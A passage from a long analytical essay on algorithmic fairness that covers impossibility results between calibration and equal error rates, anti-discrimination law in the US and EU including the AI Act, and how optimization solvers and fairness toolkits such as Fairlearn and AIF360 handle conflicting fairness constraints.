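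Race differs from a randomly assigned room because, as Hedden accepts, it is a basis of historical oppression and influences the characteristics on which tools rely. He answers that one fair predictor that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not always require meeting that criterion. The logic is right, but it leaves open whether unequal error rates are unfair in the cases that matter to courts.

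A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute emphasizes this difference. A coin's label describes one person's coin, whereas machine learning predicts what someone will do from data about similar people. On this view, the coin case doesn't settle what fairness requires of most real systems. Hedden also offers a version in which people have ordinary characteristics and only the room assignments are random, but he assumes that each score matches the individual's true probability, which nobody can guarantee for a real defendant.

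Another reply defends error-rate balance by counting a prediction as an error only if it misjudges the person's risk, whatever the outcome. If someone's coin is biased towards heads, "heads" is the right prediction even if the coin lands tails. Counted this way, the predictor makes no mistakes in either room, so its error rates are equal. This preserves the intuition that a person who poses little risk should not face a greater chance of detention because of their race. But the revised criterion is very hard to check, because an auditor can see whether someone was rearrested but not what their true risk was. It can also still conflict with calibration when race adds information about risk that is missing from the other data.

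Some philosophers defend less demanding standards for errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes Babic and Johnson King's view that fairness means caring equally about each group. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, they treat that as initial evidence of unequal care. Lazar and Stone object to a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group if its designers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their standard avoids the impossibility theorems because it demands only feasible improvements, but someone still has to judge how much worse predictions for others can get before the loss is unreasonable.

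In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, Fleisher argues that the main difficulties come from treating these criteria as necessary or sufficient conditions for fairness. If they are evidence instead, neither passing nor failing one settles whether a tool is fair. This seems the most useful part of the argument for a regulator, who could investigate the cause of unequal error rates instead of automatically banning the tool.

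Calibration has problems too. The encyclopedia also reports Hu's objection that a score calibrated for Black and white defendants, or for men and women, may still be miscalibrated for other groups the same people belong to. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. Hedden himself identifies another difficulty. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. A calibrated predictor must then use room membership. If the rooms were races, calibration would conflict with a ban on considering race, and Hedden would be inclined to give up the ban.

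*Base rate tracking* is a weaker form of calibration that requires only that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that it still conflicts with error-rate balance. If people with the outcome have an average score of y in both groups and everyone else has an average of x, the groups' averages differ by (y − x) times the difference in base rates. When the base rates differ, base rate tracking therefore requires y − x to be 1, which means perfect prediction.

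Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose another condition, called spanning. Every calibrated score meets it, and it can coexist with error-rate balance outside trivial cases. However, when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, the scores of a tool with error-rate balance cannot correspond to the same risk in both groups. A judge would have to interpret a score of seven differently depending on the defendant's race, which calibration is meant to prevent.

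None of these arguments cancels a legal requirement. A legislature can require equal error rates because it wants to spread the burden of mistakes, even if it accepts that a calibrated predictor is fair. Hedden similarly thinks there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of its effects on a disadvantaged group.

### Changing the facts

The conflict depends on imperfect prediction and unequal base rates, so better predictions should shrink it. In the earlier example, the two groups had base rates of 50% and 40%. If better data raised the PPV from 70% to 90% in both groups while the tool still missed 30% of people with the outcome, the false positive rate would fall from 30% to 7.8% in the first group and from 20% to 5.2% in the second. The gap would then be within a five-point tolerance, but people without the outcome would still be one and a half times as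 likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

Predicting a different outcome might remove the gap in base rates. Suppose 60% of people in each group reoffend, but the police arrest five out of six reoffenders in one group and four out of six in the other. The rearrest rates are then 50% and 40%. A tool that predicted actual offending would avoid the conflict, but courts do not have complete records of crimes that led to no arrest. They could look for an outcome that depends less on policing, but they would have to check that it still measures the danger they care about.

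Resampling data can also make the base rates look equal without changing anything real. Narla describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who found that resampling hiring data to equalize base rates seemed to achieve parity on conventional measures, but data from a hiring audit still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, thinks better prediction and measurement would not remove the main injustice. He argues that past and present discrimination has exposed Black Americans to conditions that raise their risk of committing crimes, and that unequal policing explains only part of the difference in recorded crime rates. A perfect risk tool would satisfy both calibration and error-rate balance, but courts using it would still detain a larger share of Black defendants, and so punish people for conditions that injustice helped to create.

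Green calls the usual approach "formal" because it examines only the moment of decision. His alternative, *substantive algorithmic fairness*, also examines what happens before and after. It includes a relational response, which aims to reduce the social inequalities that produce different base rates, and a structural response, which aims to reduce the harm that follows from an unfavourable decision. In college admissions, the relational response would distribute educational resources more equally and broaden what counts as academic achievement. The structural response would create more ways to have a comfortable life without a degree, so that less depended on admission.

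For pretrial detention, the theorem still applies under the structural response, but the unequal error rates do less harm. In the earlier example, where a flag added 100 days in jail, harmless people in group A served an average of 22.5 more days than those in group B. If a flag instead meant one day of supervision, harmless people in group A would still average four times as much supervision as those in group B, but the difference would be less than a quarter of a day.

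Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion from a very different view of fairness. He compares risk tools to a congestion charge, which may fall most heavily on poor commuters. Cutting income tax for low earners may be better than complicating the charge with exemptions. Similarly, a government could leave a fair predictor alone and address inequality elsewhere. But he notes that the most effective reforms may be politically impossible, that a software company cannot enact them, and that a local agency may need national legislation.

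Green's argument is therefore of limited use to a judge who must decide on bail now. The judge cannot equalize schools or neighbourhoods, and neither response determines which fairness criterion should give way if the law requires several. Waiting for reform also leaves the current cut-off in force, along with whatever priority order it implies.

Officials with more discretion have better options. The head of a pretrial agency may be able to offer people with high scores supervision or support instead of the usual detention. A county could raise the cut-off for everyone, so that it detains fewer harmless people in both groups without setting different rules by race. It would also release more people who go on to reoffend, so it would have to decide how much more crime to accept.

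## Which of these criteria does the law require?

The theorems matter to a legal decision-maker only if the law requires the criteria that conflict, and for the most part it doesn't. The main anti-discrimination laws in the United States and the European Union compare how often each group gets a favourable decision, and allow a difference if there is a good enough reason for it. They rarely mention error rates or predictive values. But they create a different conflict by requiring decision-makers both to ignore group membership and to avoid unequal results.

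### Title VII

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main American law against employment discrimination. Its central section, *Unlawful employment practices* in the U.S. Code (1995), contains two bans.

The ban on disparate treatment makes it unlawful to refuse to hire people, or to treat them worse at work, because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1991, a plaintiff has only had to show that one of these characteristics was a motivating factor, even if the employer had other motives. The ban depends on the employer's reasons, so no statistical criterion corresponds to it. Two employers could have identical tables of outcomes even though only one of them broke the law.

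The ban on disparate impact covers neutral rules. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black employees at a generating plant challenged a rule requiring workers to have a high school diploma or pass intelligence tests to get or transfer to certain jobs. According to FindLaw's text of the case, the company did not intend these requirements to measure the ability to learn a particular job.

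Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. As the Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the employer can then defend the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its legitimate needs with less disparate impact.

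The plaintiff's first step resembles a test for demographic parity, because plaintiffs usually compare the rates at which an employer selects people from each group. But Title VII does not require equal rates. Under one subsection, the statute cannot be read to require preferential treatment merely because a group's share of the workforce differs from its share of the population.

An employer can defend a test by showing that people who score higher on it tend to do the job better. This standard is much less demanding than calibration or predictive parity. A passing score might correctly predict good job performance 90% of the time in one group and 80% in another, and the test could still be job related.

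Title VII therefore sets a priority order. Equal selection rates give way to a job-related test, which gives way to an alternative that meets the employer's needs with a smaller disparity. An employer with an imperfect test can comply with this order even when base rates differ.

Title VII does not cover criminal justice, where the COMPAS dispute arose. Defendants can invoke the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, but since *Washington v. Davis* (1976) the Supreme Court has required proof of a discriminatory purpose. Unequal false positive rates alone would not prove a violation.

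### The four-fifths rule

Title VII doesn't specify how large a disparity has to be, but federal agencies set a threshold in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. As Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) explain in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as adverse impact, and the employer must then show that its procedure is job related. This test is demographic parity with a tolerance, and it only guides enforcement, so agencies can object to a smaller gap or overlook a larger one.

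Suppose the tool in the running example screens job applicants. It flags people it predicts will perform badly and clears the rest for an interview. It clears 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.625, so it fails the four-fifths rule even though it satisfies predictive parity. The employer would have some evidence that the tool is job related, because 70% of the people it flags in each group would perform badly, compared with 30% of the people it clears in group A and 7.5% in group B.

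The version of the tool with equal error rates clears 50% of group A and 62% of group B. That ratio of 0.81 passes, but this version clears no additional people in group A. It passes because it wrongly flags 240 people in group B instead of 60. An employer that looks only at the ratio could mistake this for progress.

The result also depends on which stage of hiring is measured. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that it is unclear whether the rule applies to screening, interviews or final hiring. If screening and interviews each have a ratio of 0.85, both stages pass, but the overall ratio is 0.72, which fails. Under Title VII, plaintiffs normally have to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but they can challenge the whole process if they show that its parts cannot be separated. That exception could matter for hiring software, which often combines a résumé parser,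 a ranking model and a cut-off from different suppliers.

Bargh and colleagues recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on selection rates. This is sensible but hard for an employer to do, because base rates depend on how the rejected applicants would have performed, which the employer never learns.

Under the Uniform Guidelines, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower on it and the difference does not show up in job performance. This resembles base rate tracking, one of the technical criteria, but the guidelines set no numerical threshold for it and call for studies of unfairness only where they are technically feasible.

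The rule may not last, because in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called the guidelines an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. But a lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* notes that the opinion does not change the statute or the regulations, and that private plaintiffs can still sue.

### New York City's Local Law 144

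Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires New York City employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates each group's *impact ratio* by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule. If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares how often people in each group score above the median.

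The law requires employers to publish these ratios but sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.625, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. The figure might still help someone suing the employer under Title VII.

Like the audit in the mortgage example, an impact ratio can miss unequal error rates. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis that made a similar criticism of 116 filed audits. The audits measured the make-up of the candidates who advanced, instead of differences in how the tools filtered qualified candidates. Some also lacked demographic data.

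They also cite a finding that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Some of the others may have believed the law did not cover their software, so the figure doesn't show how many broke it. The law places no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

### European law

The European Union's equal treatment directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The rule is lawful if it passes a proportionality test, which requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. For the hiring tool, a court would ask whether the tool helps the employer avoid poor performers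 and whether a less harmful method would be enough.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage" and does not specify which rates to compare. A claimant from group A could point to the clearance rates of 50% and 80%, or to the false positive rates of 30% and 7.5%. The employer could offer the same justification in either case. European courts can therefore consider error rates, but the directive does not require those rates to be equal.

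The EU's AI Act adds duties for the providers (developers) of high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

The Act names no fairness metric. Its reference to prohibited discrimination leads back to the directives and their proportionality test. If a metric emerges, it may come from the technical standards that European standards bodies are preparing. A system that follows the official standards will be presumed to comply, so a standards committee could end up choosing between fairness criteria.

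These duties do not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. A company that puts a hiring tool for private employers on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the tool's design.

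| Rule | What it compares | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate treatment | The employer's reasons | None |
| Title VII, disparate impact | Usually selection rates, subject to justification | None |
| Four-fifths rule | Selection rates | A ratio of 0.8, as a guide |
| Local Law 144 | Selection rates, or rates of above-median scores | None |
| EU indirect discrimination | Any particular disadvantage, subject to justification | None |
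| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Biases, without a metric | None |

None of these rules requires equal error rates or equal predictive values, so none of them creates the conflict that Chouldechova proved. The only number they set is a tolerance for unequal selection rates, and an employer whose test falls outside it can still justify the test. A court order or a new statute could impose the stricter criteria, and a judge could interpret a word like "bias" to include several of them. But anyone who says that the law requires both calibration and equal error rates should cite the text that requires them.

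### Ignoring groups and avoiding unequal results

Suppose the employer in the example wants to raise its ratio from 0.625 to 0.8. If it keeps clearing 80% of group B, it has to clear 64% of group A, which means clearing 140 more people. The simplest way is to give group A a more lenient cut-off.

Since 1991, Title VII has expressly banned employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination.

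The employer could stay within the ban by clearing some flagged applicants at random, whatever their group. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it would have to clear about 41% of them, or 206 people in group A and 82 in group B. About 202 of these 288 people would perform badly, compared with about 98 if the employer chose 140 flagged people at random from group A alone. Ignoring group membership therefore roughly doubles the number of bad hires the employer risks. An employer with a fixed number of interviews also could not clear 288 more people.

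Deleting group membership from the tool's inputs would not help. The tool in the example might never have used it, just as COMPAS does not use race, and other inputs can carry much of the same information. Sharma and Molamohammadi note, for example, that software can infer disability from proxies (characteristics that tend to go with it).

A better test might happen to narrow the gap. To narrow it deliberately without a lottery, someone usually has to compare the groups' results and find which inputs or cut-offs cause the difference. The employer might then drop an input such as breaks in employment because it counts heavily against group A. The person redesigning the tool would then have used information about group membership, even though the tool itself still does not.

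In principle, an employer can comply with Title VII's bans on both disparate treatment and disparate impact. If a test isn't job related, the employer can drop it. If it is job related and there is no suitable alternative, the disparity is lawful. If there is an alternative, the employer can adopt it. But if the employer adopts it to improve group A's results, race was arguably a motivating factor in an employment practice, which the ban on disparate treatment forbids. Refusing the alternative, however, could make the employer liable for disparate impact.

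The Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Ricci*, after a city discarded a promotion test because its results differed by race. The Justice Department now says the federal guidelines on disparate impact pressured employers to discriminate by race.

#### Design and individual decisions

One proposed solution distinguishes designing a test from applying it. Suppose two tests predict job performance equally well, and an employer picks the one with the smaller score gap between racial groups, then marks everyone the same way. Two applicants who give the same answers get the same score and the same decision, whatever their race. With separate cut-offs for each race, one of them could be hired and the other rejected, and the rejected applicant could point to race as the reason.

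*Ricci* gives this argument some support, because the Court accepted that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. The statute seems to rest on the same assumption, because an employer cannot look for an alternative with less disparate impact without comparing results by group.

The distinction is harder to maintain for software, which can search through thousands of possible designs. Suppose an optimizer searches for any inputs that narrow the gap and finds a district where nearly everyone belongs to group A. It could give extra points to all the district's residents. All applicants would face the same rule, but the effect would be close to a separate cut-off for group A. An applicant who would have passed the old test could also object that the employer changed it with race in mind, even though the new test treats everybody alike.

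A sensible test is whether the design makes sense as a way of predicting performance. Dropping an input that adds nothing to the prediction is easy to defend, because nobody has a good claim to benefit from it. A bonus for living in a district is hard to explain except as a substitute for group membership. Many cases fall in between, such as an input that predicts performance slightly but widens the gap a lot. Someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and neither ban sets that amount.

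EU law has a similar tension. A separate cut-off by race would normally be direct discrimination, but the Race Equality Directive lets member states adopt specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race.

### The data needed to test for bias

To compare groups, a company has to know who belongs to them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company can usually test for sex bias more easily than for racial bias. Without an exception, the AI Act could require a provider to look for racial bias while the GDPR prohibited it from processing the data needed to find it.

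Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The permission relied on a GDPR exception for matters of substantial public interest. The 2026 amendment deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a.

The provider must show that it could not correct the bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must secure the sensitive data, limit who can see them and record why it needed them. It may not give other parties access. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

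Article 4a also extends the permission formerly in Article 10(5) to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. A recital to the amendment gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits, which could wrongly keep some groups from a public service. Article 4a allows these organisations to look for bias but does not oblige them to. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text requires strict necessity in every case.

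The legislators therefore relaxed the privacy requirement so that companies could meet the bias requirement. They also intended this permission to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, so that providers can test their systems before they are required to.

A provider that has deleted its data may have to collect them again when it changes the tool or when different people start applying. The ban on access by other parties could also make independent audits difficult, depending on how regulators interpret it.

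The deletion rule affects the choice between using group membership to design a tool and using it in each decision. A company needs sensitive data only temporarily to compare two designs, but to apply separate cut-offs by race, it would need to know every new applicant's race for as long as it used the tool. Article 4a fits the temporary use much better, so European data law seems to favour correcting bias in the design.

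## What does an optimizer do with requirements it cannot all meet?

Suppose a court order requires a risk tool to have equal predictive values and equal error rates, and an engineer enters these requirements into an optimizer. An optimizer, or solver, is a program that searches for the best decision that satisfies a list of constraints. By default it treats each constraint as hard, meaning that no decision may violate it. If no decision satisfies them all, the program reports that the problem is infeasible and stops.

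*Handling Challenging Models*, training material from Gurobi, which sells a widely used solver, includes the log of a run on a problem with 177 constraints that could not all be met. The solver stopped almost at once and printed "Model is infeasible", a solution count of zero, and a dash in place of the best result.

At this point the solver has not relaxed anything. To get a decision from it, someone has to change the problem, usually by choosing a rule for relaxing the requirements. Different rules can lead to different decisions even when the law and the facts stay the same.

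An engineer should also check that the requirements really conflict. In *Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization*, Chinneck (2007) warns that when constraints are nonlinear, a solver can fail to find a solution that exists. Equal PPV is generally nonlinear because it compares two fractions whose numerators and denominators can all vary. A proof like Chouldechova's is therefore better evidence of impossibility than a solver's failure to find a solution.

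### Finding the conflict

Optimization researchers call a minimal conflicting set an *irreducible infeasible subsystem*. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) lists several algorithms for finding one. The simplest is the *deletion filter*, which *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) credits to Chinneck and Dravnieks. It works like this:

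1. Remove the first constraint on the list and test whether the rest have a solution.
2. If they do, put the constraint back, because the remaining conflict depends on it.
3. If they do not, leave it out permanently, because the others conflict without it.
4. Repeat for every other constraint. Those still on the list at the end form a minimal conflicting set.

In the running example, the tool has a PPV of 0.7 in group A, and its false positive and false negative rates there are both 30%. Suppose group A's results are fixed, and the list requires group B to match group A's false negative rate, PPV and false positive rate, in that order.

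Removing equal false negative rates still leaves no solution, because group B's false positive rate cannot rise above 10.7% while its PPV is 0.7. So the filter discards that requirement. Removing either equal PPV or equal false positive rates does leave a solution, so the filter puts each back and reports a conflict between the two.

If the engineer could also change group A's results, the minimal conflicting set would contain all three requirements. Because those results were treated as fixed, relaxing the requirement of equal false negative rates would not resolve the conflict.

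Users can deliberately keep a constraint out of the report of conflicting requirements by marking it as fixed. Gurobi's *How do I focus an IIS on actionable model elements* gives the example of a factory that can make at most 10 units of a product today, while two customers want 8 and 5. If the planner marks the production limit as fixed, the report highlights only the two orders. The planner can then delay an order, pay a penalty or buy more units elsewhere. Similarly, an agency that marked its budget as fixed would see only its duties to the public listed as requirements it could relax.

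The deletion filter reports only one conflict even if there are several, and which one depends on the order of the requirements in its list. For example, a car buyer wants a roof rack, leather seats and a convertible, and has a budget of 3,000. If the filter tests the budget, the rack, the leather and the convertible in that order, it reports that a convertible cannot carry a rack. If it tests the convertible first, it reports that the rack and the leather exceed the budget. As Chinneck explains, the filter returns the conflict whose first member comes latest in the list. A requirement near the top is therefore less likely to appear in the reported conflict.

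The choice of algorithm also affects which conflict is reported. The *additive method* starts with no constraints and adds them one at a time until a conflict appears. It would report the budget conflict when given the same list for which the deletion filter reported the conflict between the convertible and the rack.

Sample code from MOSEK, another solver company, randomly shuffles the list by default, so two runs on the same problem can return different conflicts. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a solver popular with researchers, cautions that tools for finding conflicts generally do not guarantee the smallest one. An official who cites one reported conflict as the reason a requirement had to give way should therefore check whether there are others.

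### Rules for relaxing requirements

The usual way to relax a constraint is to add a *slack variable*, which measures how far a decision violates it. A limit of "x is at most 2" becomes "x minus the slack is at most 2". If every constraint that might have to give way has enough slack, the problem has a solution. The solver then looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty for slack.

Gurobi's *Infeasibility Analysis* uses an example in which x must be a whole number no greater than 2, y must be at least 3, and x and y must be equal. The smallest possible total violation is 1, which the solver can reach by lowering y to 2, raising x to 3, or letting x and y differ by 1.

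One of Gurobi's options breaks such ties using the problem's original goal, which here is to make x + y as small as possible. The solver therefore lowers y to 2, and the minimum for y gives way. If the goal had been to make x + y as large as possible, the solver would have raised x to 3 and the maximum for x would have given way, again without anyone having ranked the two limits.

Gurobi can measure the total violation by adding up the violations, adding up their squares, or counting the violated constraints. According to *CPXXfeasopt and CPXfeasopt*, IBM's solver offers the same three measures, with weights. Squaring penalizes large violations more heavily, so it favours several small ones over one large one. In the example, squaring would set x at 2 and y at 2.5, which violates two requirements by half a unit each.

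Counting violations ignores their size. An agency that missed one deadline by a year would do better on this measure than one that missed two deadlines by a day each. SCIP has a function for finding the fewest constraints to relax, but Chinneck notes that the problem is NP-hard, so large cases can take too long to solve. Minimizing the number of violations can also give a very different result from minimizing their total size. In one of Chinneck's test problems, relaxing a single constraint would have allowed all the others to be met, but a method that minimized the total size of the violations left 212 constraints violated.

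Another approach is to minimize the worst violation. The engineer gives all the constraints the same slack variable, and the solver makes it as small as possible. This keeps the violation from falling entirely on one requirement, but only if the engineer measures violations in comparable units, because the solver treats a shortfall of one day the same as a shortfall of one dollar.

Units cause the same trouble in a weighted sum. *Multiple objectives*, part of the manual for the optimization modeling language AMPL, explains that the software adds all the objectives together by default. If one objective is a false positive gap of 0.2 and another is a cost of 200,000 dollars, the gap will barely affect the result. Gurobi warns that the solver may effectively ignore an objective whose weight is below one millionth.

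Ranking objectives by priority avoids having to assign them weights. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives* describes how the solver first optimizes the highest-ranked objective, then optimizes the next one using only solutions that do not make the higher one worse. A legislature can write such a ranking into law, but if it has not, the person setting up the solver has to supply one.

### The rules applied to groups A and B

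Now keep group A's results fixed and require the false negative rate to stay at 30% in both groups. In group B, the tool correctly flags 140 of the 200 people who will have the outcome. Let f be the share of the 800 harmless people in group B whom it wrongly flags. Group B's PPV is then

PPV = 0.14/(0.14 + 0.8f)

At f = 7.5%, group B's PPV is 0.7 and matches group A's, but the false positive rates are 22.5 percentage points apart. At f = 30%, the false positive rates match, but the PPVs are 33.2 points apart. Between these values, neither requirement holds exactly. Each rule picks a different point:

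| Rule | f | Harmless people flagged in B | False positive gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of gaps, equal weights | 7.5% | 60 | 22.5 points | 0 |
| Smallest sum, false positive gap weighted 1.5 times | 30% | 240 | 0 | 33.2 points |
| Smallest sum of squared gaps | 11.1% | 89 | 18.9 points | 8.8 points |
| Smallest worst gap | 14.6% | 117 | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Fewest requirements violated | 7.5% or 30% | 60 or 240 | 22.5 points or 0 | 0 or 33.2 points |
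| Priority to equal PPV | 7.5% | 60 | 22.5 points | 0 |
| Priority to equal false positive rates | 30% | 240 | 0 | 33.2 points |

An engineer who chooses equal weights to be even-handed gets the same result as one who ranks predictive parity first, and the false positive gap does not shrink.

This happens because the first additional wrong flags reduce the PPV the most. Raising f from 7.5% to 8.5% lowers group B's PPV by about 2.7 points, while raising it from 29% to 30% lowers it by only 0.8 points. An intermediate f therefore brings much of the loss in PPV but only part of the benefit. At f = 15%, for example, the gaps add up to about 31 points, compared with 22.5 at the lower end. The sum of the gaps is *concave*, meaning that its graph is shaped like an arch, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range.

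Changing the weights can therefore only switch the answer from one end to the other. The switch happens when the false positive gap counts 33.2/22.5, or about 1.476, times as much as the PPV gap. At a weight of 1.47, the solver wrongly flags 60 people in group B, and at 1.48 it wrongly flags 240. A legislature or court is unlikely to have views precise enough to distinguish those weights.

Minimizing the larger of the two gaps produces a compromise, because the larger gap is smallest when both are equal, at 15.4 points each. Whether this is better than meeting one requirement and fully violating the other depends on what the requirements are for. If a judge needs a flag to mean the same thing in both groups, a 15-point gap in PPV may defeat that purpose. A court might then prefer to keep predictive parity and admit that error rates differ.

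A tolerance also changes the results. If equal PPV has priority but the law accepts a five-point gap in PPV, the solver will use all five points to reduce the false positive gap, wrongly flagging 75 people in group B instead of 60.

As with the hiring tool, none of these solutions helps anyone in group A. Group B's false positive rate rises only because the tool flags more of its members, all of them wrongly. In the most extreme case, 180 more harmless people might go to jail for the sake of equality, with no gain in public safety. The solver does not penalize this harm because its penalties cover only gaps between groups. An engineer who objected could add a penalty for every wrong flag.

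### Defaults in fairness software

Specialized fairness software usually avoids an infeasible problem by asking the user for one criterion at a time. The user can skip even that decision if the software has a default. The defaults of several free tools differ:

| Tool | Default criterion | Default tolerance or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn, ThresholdOptimizer | Demographic parity | No tolerance |
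| Fairlearn, ExponentiatedGradient | None, the user must supply one | A setting of 0.01 |
| Fairlearn, GridSearch | None, the user must supply one | Equal weights on unfairness and error rate |
| AIF360, RejectOptionClassification | Demographic parity | 5 percentage points |
| error-parity, RelaxedThresholdOptimizer | Error-rate balance | No tolerance |

Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, from the Fairlearn toolkit, in eight evaluations. The tool described in error-parity's *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer* does nearly the same job. Both adjust an existing model's decisions separately for each group, with as few errors as the chosen criterion allows. Neither has a setting that accounts for Title VII's ban on separate cut-offs by race in employment tests. By default, the two tools would treat the running example in opposite ways.

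Suppose the model reports only whether it flags someone, and both groups' results can change. The most accurate way to achieve demographic parity is to flag 20% of each group. Fairlearn would therefore leave group B alone and remove the flags from 300 of the 500 flagged people in group A, chosen at random. The tool would then miss 72% of the people in group A who will have the outcome. To achieve error-rate balance in the most accurate way, error-parity would leave group A alone and wrongly flag 180 more people in group B.

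If flagged people are jailed, one default releases 300 people from group A and the other jails 180 harmless people from group B. The original tool makes 420 errors among the 2,000 people, Fairlearn's version makes 540, and error-parity's makes 600. An engineer who kept the default settings might not know there was a choice between these outcomes.

None of the three tools offers predictive parity, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. ThresholdOptimizer offers demographic parity and several forms of equal error rates. The function in AIF360, another toolkit, allows three measures, all based on selection rates or error rates. error-parity's *Constraints* lists four criteria and recommends error-rate balance when both kinds of error matter and base rates differ. Error-rate balance conflicts with predictive parity under those conditions, so the recommendation favors one side of the COMPAS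 dispute without mentioning that predictive parity is lost.

There may be a practical reason to leave predictive parity out. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), Baumann, Hannák and Heitz worked out how a decision-maker would maximize its own benefit while keeping positive predictive value equal across groups. In some cases, the best strategy is to select the least promising members of one group. A bank could satisfy the criterion by lending to the applicants in that group who were least likely to repay and rejecting those most likely to. Borrowers in the two groups would then repay at equal rates, but a legislator who asked for predictive parity would not want this result.

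#### Tolerances and penalties

An optimizer can violate a constraint by more than its tolerance setting. Fairlearn's ExponentiatedGradient has a default tolerance of 0.01, but it guarantees only that the violation will be at most twice the sum of that number and a measure of how far the algorithm is from the best solution. The actual gap could therefore exceed two percentage points. The tool also randomizes its predictions, so two people with identical data can get different results.

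ThresholdOptimizer has had an optional tolerance since version 0.13.0, but it doesn't apply to error-rate balance. Someone who wants approximately equal error rates could use error-parity, which allows a tolerance for them. By default, it checks the larger of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates. The user can instead combine the two gaps by adding them or by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a tool with a four-point gap in each rate passes the default test but fails both alternatives.

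Most of these tools treat fairness as a constraint and accuracy as the goal, as does *fairnessThresholder*, a function for MathWorks' commercial program MATLAB. They reduce accuracy only as much as necessary to meet the fairness limit. Fairlearn's GridSearch instead adds the error rate and the fairness violation together, with a default weight of 0.5 on each, so it may keep a large disparity if removing it would cause too many errors. An engineer who switches between these two approaches changes the priority of fairness over accuracy, even if the fairness criterion stays the same.

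#### When the software cannot meet the limit

AIF360's function searches through 5,000 combinations of settings for those that keep the gap within five points. If none does, the code in an older version (0.2.3) prints a warning and picks the combination with the lowest value of the fairness measure. The default measure is the selection rate of the "unprivileged" group minus that of the "privileged" group, so the lowest value can be the one that most disadvantages the unprivileged group. Given gaps of −30, −8 and +7 points, the code would choose −30.

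This looks like a programming mistake, since the obvious fallback is the result with the gap closest to zero. It should rarely affect the default measure, because selecting almost everyone or almost no one usually keeps the gap within the limit. Still, a user who missed the warning could deploy a result that failed the test.

### Does the optimizer choose?

In the example of groups A and B, the optimizer carries out a choice that people made when they set it up. They decided which results were fixed, how to measure violations, and how much each violation should count. Changing the weight from 1.47 to 1.48 reverses the outcome, even though the law, the data and the algorithm stay the same.

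People whose choices led to the outcome may not have intended it. The engineer who gave the two gaps equal weights may have expected a compromise. The developers who picked a default criterion did not know whether someone would use it to decide on loans or on jail. Their choice determines the result if nobody reconsiders it later, but it was not a judgement about the case.

In a few cases, nobody has made the choice, even indirectly. If the rule is to violate as few requirements as possible, groups A and B produce a tie, and the solver may return whichever solution it finds first. Its search order then determines whether 60 or 240 harmless people get flagged. The engineer can prevent this by checking for ties and asking whoever has authority over the requirements to choose between the tied solutions.

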